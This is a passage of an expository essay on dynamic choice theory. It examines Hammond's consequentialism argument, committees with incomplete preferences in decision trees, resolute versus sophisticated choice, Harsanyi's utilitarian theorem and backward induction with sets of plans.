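At p = 0, both mixtures in the independence axiom would be Z, and so equally good whatever X and Y are. If the equivalence still held, X would be at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as X, so the agent would be indifferent between every pair of options.

The same thing happens in a tree. Suppose the cold store is full, so the grower has no chance of winning a place, but the tree still includes a node where she has won one and must choose between the contract and giving her apples away. Under both plans she sells for 8. As Hammond explains his consequentialism, an agent may choose a plan if and only if its consequences are acceptable, so the grower may plan to give the apples away. By subtree consistency, she must then be willing to give them away when she really has the choice.

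This result depends on applying the condition to plans. If the condition restricts only the consequences that the agent's behaviour allows, it doesn't restrict what the grower does at a node she can't reach, because she sells for 8 whatever she would do there. Step 2 of the proof then fails at p = 0, since her behaviour allows the only feasible result even if she would never give the apples away. On this weaker reading, zero probabilities would cause no problem in trees with known odds. Hammond avoids the problem by removing every branch with zero probability before applying his assumptions.

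For uncertain events, the restriction makes Hammond's sure-thing principle stricter than Savage's. Savage allowed null events, which an agent treats as if they could not happen. If E is null, the agent may prefer X to Y given E but be indifferent between "X if E, otherwise Z" and "Y if E, otherwise Z". Hammond's version rules this out, so the agent must give some weight to every event in the tree.

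Hammond thinks it is excusable to leave out branches with probability zero when a single agent is deciding, because there is no good reason to keep them. They matter in game theory, where we check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium by asking what would happen if a player departed from it. The departure has probability zero in equilibrium, but the other players' reactions to it may deter the player from making it.

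Hammond's solution is to allow infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal is a positive number so small that no finite number of copies of it adds up to more than 1. If unlikely branches have infinitesimal probabilities instead of zero, the proofs of ordering and independence still work almost unchanged.

With further assumptions, the agent then compares options by their ordinary expected utilities and uses infinitesimal chances only to break ties. Suppose the grower's utility equals the money she receives. Two lotteries each give her 10, except that with an infinitesimal probability one gives her 13 and the other gives her 8. She prefers the lottery that could give her 13, but she would trade either one for a certain 10.01.

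### From preferences back to behaviour

Hammond's assumptions imply that when only the agent moves in a decision tree, its behaviour must follow an ordering. If the tree also has chance nodes, the behaviour must satisfy independence, and event nodes add the sure-thing principle. Conversely, in each case, any preferences that meet the relevant conditions produce behaviour that satisfies his assumptions.

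We can show this with the rule that works in trees without chance, under which the agent is willing to make any move that keeps one of its best feasible options within reach. The rule satisfies subtree consistency because it depends only on what remains feasible. To show that it also satisfies Hammond's consequentialism, we work backwards from the tips of the tree and check that, from every node onwards, the options the agent might end up with are exactly the best members of the feasible set.

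- At a tip there is only one consequence, so the claim is trivial.
- At a decision node, suppose the claim holds on every branch. The agent's behaviour then allows exactly the best options overall, for the same reason as in trees without chance. This step depends on having an ordering.
- At a chance node, suppose again that the claim holds on every branch, and take any plan's mixture of results from those branches. Replace its parts, one at a time, with a best option from the same branch. By independence, no replacement makes the mixture worse, and replacing a part that wasn't among the best makes it strictly better, because every branch has positive probability. The best mixtures are therefore exactly the mixtures of best options.
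- At an event node, the same argument works with the sure-thing principle in place of independence.

At the start of the grower's original tree, the chance of frost is one in four and utility equals money. If she wins the ballot, the contract is worth 13 and waiting is worth 9.5, so she would sign. Entering the ballot is then worth 10.5, which is more than the 10 she can get by selling today, so she enters. She would reach the same decision by ranking whole plans at the outset, because the ballot and the contract are together worth 10.5, compared with 10 for selling today and 8.75 for the ballot and waiting.

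Because the converse holds, Hammond's assumptions can't establish anything more about the agent's preferences. They don't require the agent to have any particular attitude to risk or to maximise expected utility.

### What continuity adds

To get expected utility, Hammond adds a condition on how behaviour responds to small changes in probability. It concerns a sequence of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, where those probabilities approach positive limits. If the agent is willing to make a move in every tree far enough along the sequence, it must also be willing to make it in the tree with the limiting probabilities.

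With this condition, the agent's preferences over lotteries are continuous. A theorem of Herstein and Milnor then shows that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

When events have no known odds, an agent's choices alone don't show how likely she thinks they are. Suppose the grower chooses as if an extra pound has three times as much weight if there is a frost as if there isn't. She might think a frost is three times as likely as no frost. Or she might think the two equally likely, but need money three times as much after a frost. Hammond assumes that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state, and then interprets the weights as probabilities, which makes the probability of frost 3/4.

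But a grower who needs money more after a frost could rank lotteries over money the same way in both states. The assumption therefore doesn't exclude her, and for her the 3/4 would be wrong. Hammond could reply that a pound she badly needs is a different consequence from a pound she doesn't. As with the polite guest, the result depends on how finely we describe the consequences.

Without continuity, an agent may need more than one utility function. Suppose a patient wants above all to minimise her chance of dying, and considers anything else only when the chances are equal. One operation has a 10 per cent risk of death and leaves her with a limp if she survives. Another has a slightly higher risk but cures her completely if she survives. She chooses the limp whether the extra risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. She chooses the cure only when the two risks are equal. Her choice switches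 abruptly when the extra risk reaches zero, which violates continuity.

We can describe her preferences with two utility functions, much as Hammond does for a similar example. The first gives 0 to death and 1 to anything else, and the second gives 1 to a complete cure and 0 to anything else. She compares expected values on the first function and uses the second only to break ties. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. They are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two options with the same third one multiplies the difference between their expected values by the same positive number on both functions. No single utility function could represent them, because if it ranked a cure above a limp, that advantage would outweigh a small enough extra risk of death.

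A committee could use the same structure by ranking its members. Member 1 decides, and the committee consults member 2 only when member 1 is exactly indifferent. This committee ranks A above A-minus, A-minus above B, and B above B-minus. It has no preference gaps and satisfies all of Hammond's assumptions except continuity, which is optional. It does this without setting a rate of exchange between its members' utilities. But it chooses A-minus over B even though member 2 gets 0 from A-minus and 4 from B, and it would do the same however much member 2 stood to lose.

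## Where a committee that decides by unanimity breaks the assumptions

A committee can satisfy Hammond's conditions on behaviour by ranking its members, but then member 1 overrules member 2 whenever member 1 has a preference. A committee that keeps its preference gaps needs another rule for moving through a decision tree. The simplest rule ignores history. At each decision node, the committee considers only the remaining tree, finds the undominated plans for it, and is willing to make any move that begins one of them. In a single choice, it therefore accepts any undominated option. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal treatment of agents with preference gaps, calls this rule Maximality and treats it as the standard one.

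This committee satisfies three of Hammond's four conditions. Its rule covers every finite tree. Each of these trees has at least one undominated plan, so the committee always has a move it is willing to make. And because it considers only the options that remain, it is subtree consistent. If the gaps in its preferences conflict with Hammond's assumptions, they must therefore conflict with the fourth, consequentialism, which means that in some tree Φ(T), the set of consequences its behaviour allows, will differ from C(F), the set it would accept from the same feasible set in a single choice.

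Three small trees show how this happens. The first two use the earlier options A = (4, 1), A-minus = (3, 0), B = (1, 4) and B-minus = (0, 3).

### Tree 1: A, or a choice between B and A-minus

At the root of Tree 1, the committee can take A, which ends the tree, or move to a second node, where it chooses between B and A-minus. If offered all three options at once, it would accept A or B but not A-minus, because both members prefer A to A-minus. So C(F) = {A, B}.

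Two of the three plans are undominated: taking A, and moving on to take B. The committee is therefore willing to move on. At the second node, A is no longer available, and the committee is willing to take either A-minus or B because it has a preference gap between them. If it takes A-minus, each member gets one unit less than A would have given them. So Φ(T) contains all three options, while C(F) contains only two.

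This committee satisfies the contraction condition in Hammond's proof, because an option that is undominated in a large set is also undominated in any pair drawn from it. But it violates expansion. Since B is in C(F) and the committee is willing to choose A-minus from the pair {B, A-minus}, expansion requires A-minus to be in C(F) too, and it is not.

Whether the committee can end up with A-minus depends on the order in which it is offered the options. If it can take B at the root or move on to choose between A and A-minus, it ends up with A or B, because at the second node it takes only A. It also ends up with A or B if it can take A-minus at the root or move on to choose between A and B, because moving on and taking A dominates taking A-minus. It can end up with A-minus only if it can take A at the root or move on to choose between B and A-minus, even though all three trees have the same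 feasible set.

The loss in Tree 1 need not be small. If A-minus were worse than A by 2.9 for each member, at (1.1, −1.9), member 1 would still prefer it to B, so the committee would still be willing to take it. Losses can also accumulate. Suppose the committee holds A and someone offers to swap it for B, then B for A-minus, then A-minus for B-minus, and then B-minus for a version of A that is two units worse. Each swap is between options with a preference gap, so the committee is willing to make it. If the offers continue this way, twenty swaps take the committee from (4, 1) to (−6, −9).

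*Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2009) gives an example with the same structure but a single decision-maker. She can take 0 or move on to a second node, where she chooses between a sure loss of 1 and a bet that loses 2 if some event occurs and wins 2 if it doesn't. She has no odds for the event, and prefers one gamble to another only if it pays more in both cases. The two cases correspond to the two committee members. The sure loss is worse than 0 in both cases, but neither the sure loss nor the bet is better than the other in both.

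Huntley and Troffaes have the agent judge whole plans at the start, so she satisfies Hammond's consequentialism by construction and violates subtree consistency instead. Of the plans she accepts at the start, the only one that reaches the second node takes the bet. If the tree began at the second node, she would also accept losing 1. The assumption this mismatch violates therefore depends on which one the agent is built to satisfy.

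They also show that working backwards from the tips isn't itself the problem. With her preferences, we can discard dominated plans at the last nodes, compare the survivors at earlier nodes, and get exactly the plans that are undominated in the whole tree. In Tree 1, both B and A-minus survive at the second node, and A-minus drops out at the root, where we compare it with A. A committee that ignores history compares B with A-minus again when it reaches the second node, and no longer takes into account that A-minus was eliminated at the root.

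We can't repair this with a better rule for choosing among incomparable options. Huntley and Troffaes prove that applying a rule for single choices to whole plans is subtree consistent in every tree only if the rule comes from an ordering. Hammond had found a similar limit in his 1977 paper *Dynamic Restrictions on Metastatic Choice*. According to its abstract in the University of Warwick's list of his papers, *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, an individual's choice of a single lasting policy can be expanded into consistent choices in every tree only if the individual's choices correspond to an ordering.

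A committee that looks ahead could still avoid the loss in Tree 1. Before leaving the root, it could see that it might later take A-minus, and take A while it can. Gustafsson discusses a policy of this kind, called self-regulation, in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An agent that follows it avoids, where possible, any option that could lead, through its own permissible later choices, to a result it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the plans.

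The careful committee does nothing that both members would regret. But its behaviour allows only A, although it would have accepted B in a single choice, so it still violates Hammond's consequentialism. Anyone who controls the order of its choices can control the result. If it is offered A at the root, with B and A-minus to follow, it always ends up with A, which member 1 prefers to B. If it is offered B at the root, with A and B-minus to follow, it always ends up with B. In the next tree, the careful committee can't satisfy even the weaker condition that someone who finds Hammond's too strict might propose, which is that behaviour never leads to an unacceptable outcome.

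### Tree 2: two menus

At the root of Tree 2, the committee chooses between two menus, {B, A-minus} and {A, B-minus}. At the next node, it chooses an option from the menu it picked. Over all four options, C(F) is again {A, B}.

The first menu contains A-minus and B, and the second contains A and B-minus. The committee has a preference gap between the two options in each menu, so it may end up with A-minus although A was in the second menu, or with B-minus although B was in the first. Φ(T), the set of outcomes the committee may reach, therefore contains all four options.

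Foresight doesn't help, because neither menu is safe. Self-regulation tells the agent to avoid risky moves where it can, and here it can't. Suppose the committee expects to choose at random within whichever menu it picks. Each menu then gives each member an expected utility of 2:

- {B, A-minus}: (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for member 1 and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for member 2;
- {A, B-minus}: (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for member 1 and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for member 2.

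A coin toss between A and B would give each of them 2.5.

Gustafsson constructs a tree with a similar trap for an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts with a gamble that gives an equal chance of each. It can switch to a slightly worse version of the gamble, or wait until it learns which option it has won. If it waits, it will exchange whatever it has won for a doubly worsened version of the option it prefers to that one. It would reject either result in a direct choice among all the plans, but self-regulation excludes neither, so the agent is certain to lose. The committee in Tree 2 might avoid a loss by happening to take B from the first menu or A from the second, but at the second node it has no reason to take the better option.

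We can also describe Tree 2 as a series of trades. The committee holds A and can swap it for B. If it swaps, it can then exchange B for A-minus, and if it keeps A, it can exchange A for B-minus. Swapping twice leaves it with A-minus, which is worse than the A it could have kept by refusing every offer. Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability forbids an agent that knows the tree from doing this. But the committee might also keep A and then exchange it for B-minus. Both members would have been better off with B, but the principle rules out only results that are worse than refusing every offer, and the committee doesn't prefer A to B-minus. Hammond's condition is stronger and excludes both results.

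### Tree 3: a coin toss

Tree 3 begins with a fair coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the committee chooses between a = (4, 0) and b = (0, 1). If it lands tails, the committee chooses between c = (1, 0) and d = (0, 4). Member 1 prefers a and c, and member 2 prefers b and d, so the committee has a preference gap between the options at each choice. The committee has four plans.

| Plan | Member 1's expected utility | Member 2's expected utility |
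|---|---|---|
| a if heads, c if tails | 2.5 | 0 |
| a if heads, d if tails | 2 | 2 |
| b if heads, c if tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b if heads, d if tails | 0 | 2.5 |

Both members prefer "a, then d" to "b, then c", and the other three plans are undominated. In a single choice among the four lotteries, the committee would therefore accept any except "b, then c". In the tree, it is willing to take either option after heads and either after tails, so it could carry out any of the four plans, including "b, then c".

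Chance moves first in this tree, so the committee can't protect itself by choosing carefully at the start. It also never makes two choices in succession, because each run of the tree reaches only one of its two decision nodes. The careful committee therefore behaves the same way here as the one that ignores history.

The loss is in expectation and can't be seen in any single run. If the coin lands heads and the committee takes b, member 2 gets 1 instead of the 0 they would get under the other plan. If it lands tails and the committee takes c, member 1 gets 1 instead of 0. In Trees 1 and 2, both members would have preferred another available outcome to the one they got, but here there is no such outcome. If the coin is tossed twice and lands once each way, "b, then c" gives each member a total of 1 and "a, then d" gives each a total of 4, assuming their utilities add up across tosses.

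Before the toss, each member compares plans by expected utility, and by that standard both lose 1.5, even though no outcome in a single run is worse for everyone. They would agree to let member 1 decide after heads and member 2 after tails, since each would give up a gain of 1 in one case for a gain of 4 in the other. Once the coin has landed, one of them has nothing to gain from the agreement, and a committee that ignores history does not count it in the other's favor. The committee could uphold the agreement by keeping to a plan, but it would then no longer be subtree consistent.

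The example also works if the coin is biased. If the probability of heads is p, "a, then d" gives member 1 an expected utility of 4p, and "b, then c" gives 1 − p. For member 2, the figures are 4(1 − p) and p. Both members prefer "a, then d" whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The committee can reach this result while satisfying independence, even though no path through Tree 3 contains more than one choice. Independence covers only a tree in which the agent chooses on one branch and has a fixed result on the other, and getting from "b, then c" to "a, then d" means changing both branches. Replacing b with a takes us from (0.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 0), which is a gap, and then replacing c with d takes us to (2, 2), which is another gap. Together, the two replacements are an improvement for both members. If being willing to take either option always meant a tie, and ties were transitive, two such steps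 could never add up to an improvement.

### Fixed weights

A fixed-weight committee uses the same weights at every node. With equal weights, A and B tie, and both beat A-minus and B-minus. In Tree 1, the committee takes A or moves on to take B, and it never takes A-minus at the second node. In Tree 2, it takes B from the first menu or A from the second. In Tree 3, it takes a after heads and d after tails, each with a total of 4 against the alternative's 1. In each tree, the outcomes it can reach are exactly those it would accept in a single choice.

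Unequal weights work too, though less obviously. With a weight of 0.7 on member 1 and 0.3 on member 2, the committee ranks A-minus above B, so in Tree 1 it would take A-minus if it reached the second node. But it takes A at the root and never reaches that node. In Tree 2, it picks the second menu and takes A.

Tree 3 shows the effect of fixed weights more clearly. Let w be member 1's weight and 1 − w member 2's. The committee is willing to take b after heads only if 1 − w is at least 4w, so w can be at most 0.2. It is willing to take c after tails only if w is at least 4(1 − w), so w must be at least 0.8. No single weight allows both, so no fixed-weight committee follows the plan of taking b after heads and c after tails. A unanimous committee that follows this plan acts as though member 2 were far more important after heads and member 1 far more important after tails, although the coin toss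 gives it no reason to change their relative importance.

The result holds for every tree with known odds, because a committee with fixed weights maximises expected utility and so, by the converse of Hammond's theorem, satisfies his assumptions.

If events have no known odds, the members must also agree on how likely they are. Suppose an uncertain event replaces the coin in Tree 3, and member 1 gives "heads" a probability of 0.1 while member 2 gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the committee still takes a after heads and d after tails. Each member now expects only 0.4 from that plan (4 × 0.1), but would expect 0.9 from taking b after heads and c after tails. The fixed-weight committee has therefore chosen the plan both members think is worse. To avoid this, it would have to multiply each member's weight by the probability that member had given to the outcome that occurred. After heads, member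 2's weight would then be nine times member 1's, and the committee would take b. Its choices would be consistent again, but it would no longer maximise the same weighted sum in every decision.

Fixed weights also shrink each gap in the committee's preferences to a single point. If both members' utility from B changes by t, a committee with equal weights is indifferent between A and the altered B only at t = 0. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is indifferent only at t = 1.2. Someone with two aims she can't compare may well deny that any such precise point exists.

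### From consistent social choice to a utilitarian sum

In the second half of his 1992 paper, Hammond applies his theorem to societies as well as individuals. He argues that a society whose decisions satisfy his conditions must maximise a sum of its members' welfare. This conclusion resembles classical utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total welfare. His argument builds on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

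Hammond describes each social consequence as a list of personal consequences, one for each person. A personal consequence covers everything ethically relevant to that person, including their tastes, interests and talents. He requires society's behaviour rule to satisfy his conditions, including continuity, in decision trees with these consequences, and adds three assumptions.

- *Free combination.* Any personal consequence for one person can occur with any personal consequence for another. In one and the same outcome, one person might live under high taxes and another under low taxes. Hammond accepts that this may be impossible in practice.
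- *Only each person's own lottery matters.* If two social lotteries give every person the same chances of the same personal consequences, society treats them as equivalent. Hammond calls this individualistic consequentialism.
- *One-person decisions.* If a tree affects only one person's prospects, society acts on a rule for that person's welfare. The rule satisfies Hammond's conditions and doesn't depend on what everyone else will get. He calls this individual welfarism.

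The second assumption excludes some ordinary concerns about how people fare together. Suppose a rescuer can make one attempt that has an even chance of saving two miners and otherwise saves neither, or she can toss a coin to decide which one to save. Each miner has an even chance of survival either way, so on Hammond's assumption the two policies are equally good. Many people would prefer the coin toss, because it guarantees that somebody survives. Hammond holds that once a personal consequence includes everything relevant to that person, nobody has a further stake in how one person's luck is correlated with another's.

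The proof has four steps.

1. By the main theorem and continuity, society maximises the expected value of some social welfare function w. For the same reason, the rule for one-person decisions maximises the expected value of a welfare function for each person.
2. Suppose two social lotteries, p and q, give every person the same expected welfare. Change one person's lottery from q to p and leave everyone else's alone. This is a one-person decision between equally good prospects, so society is indifferent. Repeat this for each person in turn. Since society's indifference is transitive, it is indifferent between p and q.
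3. The expected value of w therefore depends only on the list of people's expected welfares. If we toss a fair coin to decide between two social lotteries, each person's expected welfare is the average of what the two would give, and so is the expected value of w. The same holds for any other odds. The only functions that behave like this for all mixtures are weighted sums, plus a constant. This is Harsanyi's theorem.
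4. Every weight must be positive, because in a one-person decision society has to prefer what is better for that person. Since the unit of each welfare function is arbitrary, Hammond can absorb the weights into the units, which leaves a simple sum.

Here is an example of step 2 with two people. Under p, the first has a welfare of 2 and the second has 3, both for certain. Under q, the first has an even chance of 4 or 0, and the second an even chance of 5 or 1. Society is indifferent to replacing the first person's gamble with a certain 2, and then to replacing the second person's gamble with a certain 3. So it must be indifferent between p and q.

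A committee agent can accept almost all of the extra assumptions in utilitarian arguments of this kind, which are the subject of most objections. Its members are expected-utility maximisers, so each cares only about their own lottery. If both are exactly indifferent between two lotteries, the committee is too, and this is a true tie, because any improvement for both members breaks it. Under the unanimity rule used so far, the committee does violate individual welfarism. It does not prefer (4, 1) to (3, 1), since member 2 is indifferent between them. A slightly weaker version of unanimity, in which one member's preference is enough if the others are indifferent, avoids this violation. A committee that uses it conflicts with Hammond's argument only at the first step, which requires society to have an ordering. For an agent with several aims, the case for a weighted sum therefore depends almost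 entirely on the assumptions about trees.

The remaining assumptions exclude some alternatives. A committee that obeyed member 1, and accepted any option when member 1 was indifferent, would have an ordering that satisfies independence and continuity. Individual welfarism excludes it because it wouldn't follow member 2 when only member 2's prospects are at stake. A committee that consults member 2 only to break member 1's ties satisfies individual welfarism, and only continuity excludes it. Under both assumptions, every member has a positive weight, so a large enough gain for member 2 can always outweigh a given loss for member 1.

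The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Hammond can write the result as an unweighted sum only because he chooses units of individual welfare that make the weights equal. He defines a person's welfare as whatever society ought to maximise when its decisions affect only that person, so it needn't be happiness or the satisfaction of their preferences. In his theory, comparisons between people express society's preferences for people of different kinds, such as a preference for healthy people over sick ones. He admits that this moves the indeterminacy of earlier theories into the individual welfare functions, and calls the formal structure "an empty shell" that substantive ethical judgements must fill.

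The same structure applies to decisions about who will exist. Hammond assumes that if a person will never exist whatever we do, any decision on their behalf is acceptable. Their welfare is then a constant, which he sets at zero. Zero is the level at which it is right to bring someone into existence, which can be higher than the level at which they would be glad to be alive. Society must then either rank a small, prosperous population against a much larger and poorer one or be exactly indifferent between them.

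## Committees that adopt a plan and keep to it

In Tree 1, a committee that ignores history may take A-minus because, at the second node, it disregards the fact that it could have had A. Suppose instead that, at the root, the committee chooses any undominated plan for the whole tree and then follows it at every later node.

In Tree 1, the committee adopts one of two undominated plans, taking A or moving on to take B, so it never ends up with A-minus. In Tree 2, it plans to take B from one menu or A from the other, and neither menu is a trap any more. In Tree 3, it adopts one of the three undominated plans, so it never follows "b, then c".

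The committee always does what it planned, so it is dynamically consistent. It also satisfies Hammond's consequentialism in Trees 1 and 2, where it may end up with A or B, just as it would if it chose once from all the options. If we rearrange the three options in Tree 1, the committee still ends up with A or B, because it judges plans only by their consequences. Someone who controls the order of the choices can control the careful committee's result, but not this committee's.

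This committee gives up subtree consistency. At the second node of Tree 1, it takes B and refuses A-minus, though it would have been willing to take either if the tree had begun there.

Tree 3 is harder to classify because Φ(T) combines moves that are acceptable one at a time. Before the committee settles on a plan, every move in the tree belongs to some undominated plan. So the acceptable moves at each node are the same as if the committee had started there, and Φ(T) still includes "b, then c".

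In *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) use a tree of this kind to show that a set of acceptable plans can contain information that lists of acceptable moves leave out. In Tree 3, the lists omit that b is acceptable only with d, and c only with a. Hammond's format can describe the committee accurately only once the committee has adopted a particular plan. If the plan is "a, then d", the committee will take only a after heads, although it would have taken either a or b if it had started there. This again violates subtree consistency.

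### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

McClennen calls adopting a plan and keeping to it "resolute choice". Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, compares it with two alternatives, using an example from Hammond's 1976 paper. A man is considering whether to try an addictive drug. His first choice is to take it for a while and then stop, his second is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But he knows that once he starts, he will prefer to continue.

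A myopic chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts that he wouldn't stop, so he never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned, even though by then he would prefer to continue.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* calls an agent myopic if it treats each choice as the only one it will ever make, and naive if it compares whole plans without asking whether it will carry them out. The committee that ignores history is naive in this sense, and the careful committee is sophisticated.

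McClennen also separated the requirements that Hammond's argument combines. He divided Hammond's consequentialism into simple reduction (judging whole plans by their consequences alone) and coincidence of normal and extensive form (choosing in the tree as one would among whole plans). *Consequentialist constructions* also lists separability, which is subtree consistency, and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency requires the plans acceptable at a later node to be exactly the remaining parts of the initially acceptable plans that lead there.

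Lotito writes in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that McClennen showed that the conditions together imply an ordering and independence. An agent with preference gaps must therefore violate at least one of the conditions, and in Tree 1 each way of choosing violates a different one.

| Way of choosing | Possible outcomes in Tree 1 | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | A, B or A-minus | Dynamic consistency |
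| Sophisticated | A | Coincidence of normal and extensive form |
| Resolute | A or B | Separability |

Only the resolute committee gets the same results in the tree as in a single choice.

### Why the plan never requires an act that every member opposes

If the members of a committee maximise expected utility and every branch has positive probability, an undominated plan never requires the committee to do something when every member would prefer an available alternative. The man who resolves to stop taking the drug, by contrast, has to act against his preference at the time. Resolute choice would be much less attractive if it required the same of a committee.

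Let P be an undominated plan and n a decision node that the committee might reach by following it. Suppose that at n every member prefers some other way of continuing, Q, to what remains of P. Now consider a plan P′ that is identical to P except that it follows Q from n onwards. P and P′ have the same consequences unless the committee reaches n. For each member i, let qᵢ be the probability, judged from the root, of reaching n. Then, for that member,

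expected utility of P′ − expected utility of P = qᵢ × (expected utility of Q at n − expected utility of the rest of P at n).

Both factors on the right are positive for every member, so every member prefers P′ to P. But P′ was available at the root, so P was dominated, contrary to what we assumed.

The members don't have to agree about the probabilities, because only the sign of the difference matters. If they disagree about the odds in Tree 3 so strongly that both prefer "b, then c", the committee may adopt that plan but not "a, then d", which a committee with equal weights would still follow.

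The proof assumes that every member satisfies independence. If one doesn't, changing what happens after n may affect how much that member values the other branches, and then the equation no longer holds. The drug taker is a different kind of exception, because his preferences change between the root and the later node.

Positive probability matters because a plan also covers nodes that the committee won't reach if it follows the plan. Suppose the committee can take B at the root or move on to choose between A and A-minus. The plan "take B, but at the second node take A-minus" is undominated, since it results in B. But if the committee moved on by mistake and then followed the plan, it would take A-minus even though both members prefer A. To prevent this, the committee can require its plan to be undominated from every node onwards, including the nodes it doesn't expect to reach.

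The converse of the theorem is false, because a plan can be dominated even if the members don't unanimously oppose any of its moves. In the original Tree 3, member 2 wants b after heads and member 1 wants c after tails, so the members don't unanimously oppose either move in "b, then c". To avoid dominated plans, the committee therefore has to compare whole plans rather than only check each move as it comes up.

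### Working backwards with sets of plans

Comparing whole plans can be a lot of work. If a chance node leads to ten decision nodes with three options at each, there are 59,049 plans. An expected-utility maximiser avoids comparing them all by using backward induction, also called dynamic programming. It finds the best option at each of the last decision nodes, replaces each node with the expected utility of its best option, and moves back towards the root.

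According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), agents who abandon separability cannot use this shortcut, because it relies on Bellman's principle, which no longer holds for them. Under that principle, what remains of a best plan is itself best for the remaining problem.

A version of Bellman's principle still holds for a committee, however, because the theorem above shows that whatever remains of an undominated plan is undominated in the remaining tree. The committee can therefore discard dominated options at the last nodes without losing any plan it might want. It can't replace a node with a single number, because several incomparable options may survive there, so it has to carry the whole set of them back towards the root.

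Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, illustrate this method with a walker who is unsure of the odds. She has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, each corresponding to a committee member. She prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution.

A walker in the Lake District must decide whether to take a waterproof. With it, the walk is worth 10 to her if it rains and 15 if it doesn't. Without it, the walk is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it doesn't. She can also buy a newspaper first and read the forecast. On her best estimate, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper will forecast rain. Rain then has a probability of 0.7 if the paper forecasts it and 0.2 if it doesn't. But she gives this estimate only 90 per cent of the weight and allows the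 other 10 per cent to follow any probability distribution.

There are six plans. The walker works backwards as follows.

1. Without the newspaper, some of her distributions favour taking the waterproof and others favour leaving it behind. She keeps both plans.
2. If the newspaper forecasts rain, every distribution favours taking it. If the forecast is dry, every distribution favours leaving it. Of the four plans that involve buying the newspaper, only "follow the forecast" survives.
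3. At the root, she compares the three remaining plans. If the newspaper costs 0.5, buying it and following the forecast is better than the other two on every distribution.

If we raise the price to 1, she can no longer rank the three plans, and she has to pick one and keep to it.

Only an ordering makes a rule for choosing whole plans subtree consistent in every tree, a property that Huntley and Troffaes call subtree perfectness. But they prove that backward induction needs less. Apart from a technical condition, it requires only that:

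- discarding unacceptable options doesn't change which of the others are acceptable;
- an option that is acceptable in a large set is also acceptable in any smaller set that contains it;
- if an option is acceptable when mixed with a fixed result on another branch, it is also acceptable without the mixing.

Unanimity satisfies all three conditions. The second is the general form of contraction. Expansion, which the committee violates, isn't one of the three. So every plan that is acceptable at the root must remain acceptable later, but a plan that is acceptable from a later node onwards, such as taking A-minus in Tree 1, need not be part of any plan that was acceptable at the root.

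In Tree 3, the procedure keeps both a and b after heads, and both c and d after tails, because the committee has a preference gap between the options at each node. At the chance node, the procedure forms the four combinations and discards the one with b after heads and c after tails, because both members prefer the one with a after heads and d after tails.

The elimination happens at a chance node, where there is nothing to decide. Huntley and Troffaes mention a similar method by Kikuti and colleagues that compares plans only at decision nodes. In Tree 3, that method would keep all four plans unless we added a decision node before the coin toss.

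The committee saves less computation when its preferences have gaps. In the tree with ten decision nodes, an expected-utility maximiser needs to carry back only one option from each. If two incomparable options survive at every node, the committee has 1,024 plans left to compare at the root. If it needs only one undominated plan, it can find one with less computation by maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities with positive weights.

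### Rules that need less than a plan

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested a simpler rule for agents with preference gaps, which is never to choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. He is interested in such agents because his proposal for designing AI systems that willingly let people shut them down relies on gaps, as *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains. Others had argued that gaps would lead such systems into dominated choices.

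The rule works in Tree 1. If the committee moves on, it has turned down A, so it can't take A-minus and must take B. The rule also works in Tree 2, where choosing the menu {B, A-minus} means turning down A, and choosing {A, B-minus} means turning down B. It would also stop the earlier series of twenty swaps, because the committee would refuse the second swap.

The committee still has to look ahead. If it turned down A and moved to a node where every option was worse than A, it couldn't obey the rule, so it has to avoid such nodes in advance.

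In Tree 3, the rule has no effect, because the committee hasn't turned anything down when the coin lands. It may take b after heads and c after tails. The rule covers only options the committee has turned down, so it doesn't apply to the choice the committee would have made if the coin had landed the other way.

This gets worse if we add to Tree 3 a sure option, worth 0.9 to each member, that the committee can take before the toss. The committee can reasonably turn it down, because "A, then d" is worth 2 to each. After heads, b is worth 0 to member 1 and 1 to member 2. Member 2 prefers b to the sure option, so the committee doesn't consider b worse, and Thornley's rule permits it. After tails, c is worth 1 to member 1 and 0 to member 2, so the rule permits c too. A committee disposed to make both choices gives each member an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the 0.9 it turned down,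 although no single choice breaks the rule.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a more demanding rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent may choose a new plan, but only one that is acceptable now and that no other currently acceptable plan dominated at an earlier node. The essay proves that if the agent is certain about the tree, or if its uncertainty doesn't depend on its own plans, then any plan that is acceptable now will remain acceptable, and any continuation that is acceptable later is part of a plan that was acceptable before.

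These results are enough for Trees 1 and 2, but they don't settle Tree 3 if the committee may choose a new plan after the toss. Because "b, then d" and "a, then c" are both acceptable at the root, b remains acceptable after heads and c remains acceptable after tails. A committee that reconsiders after the toss could therefore be disposed to take b after heads and c after tails, even though each choice belongs to an undominated plan. The essay does say that agents select plans covering every contingency, and an agent that keeps to one of these plans avoids the problem. In Tree 3, then, the committee must keep to the plan it picked, and it isn't enough for each move to belong to some plan it could have picked.

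### Is the past out of reach?

At the second node of Tree 1, the committee refuses A-minus because of an option it can no longer have. Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake because a lost opportunity, like the price of a cinema ticket once the film has begun, is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what the agent does next.

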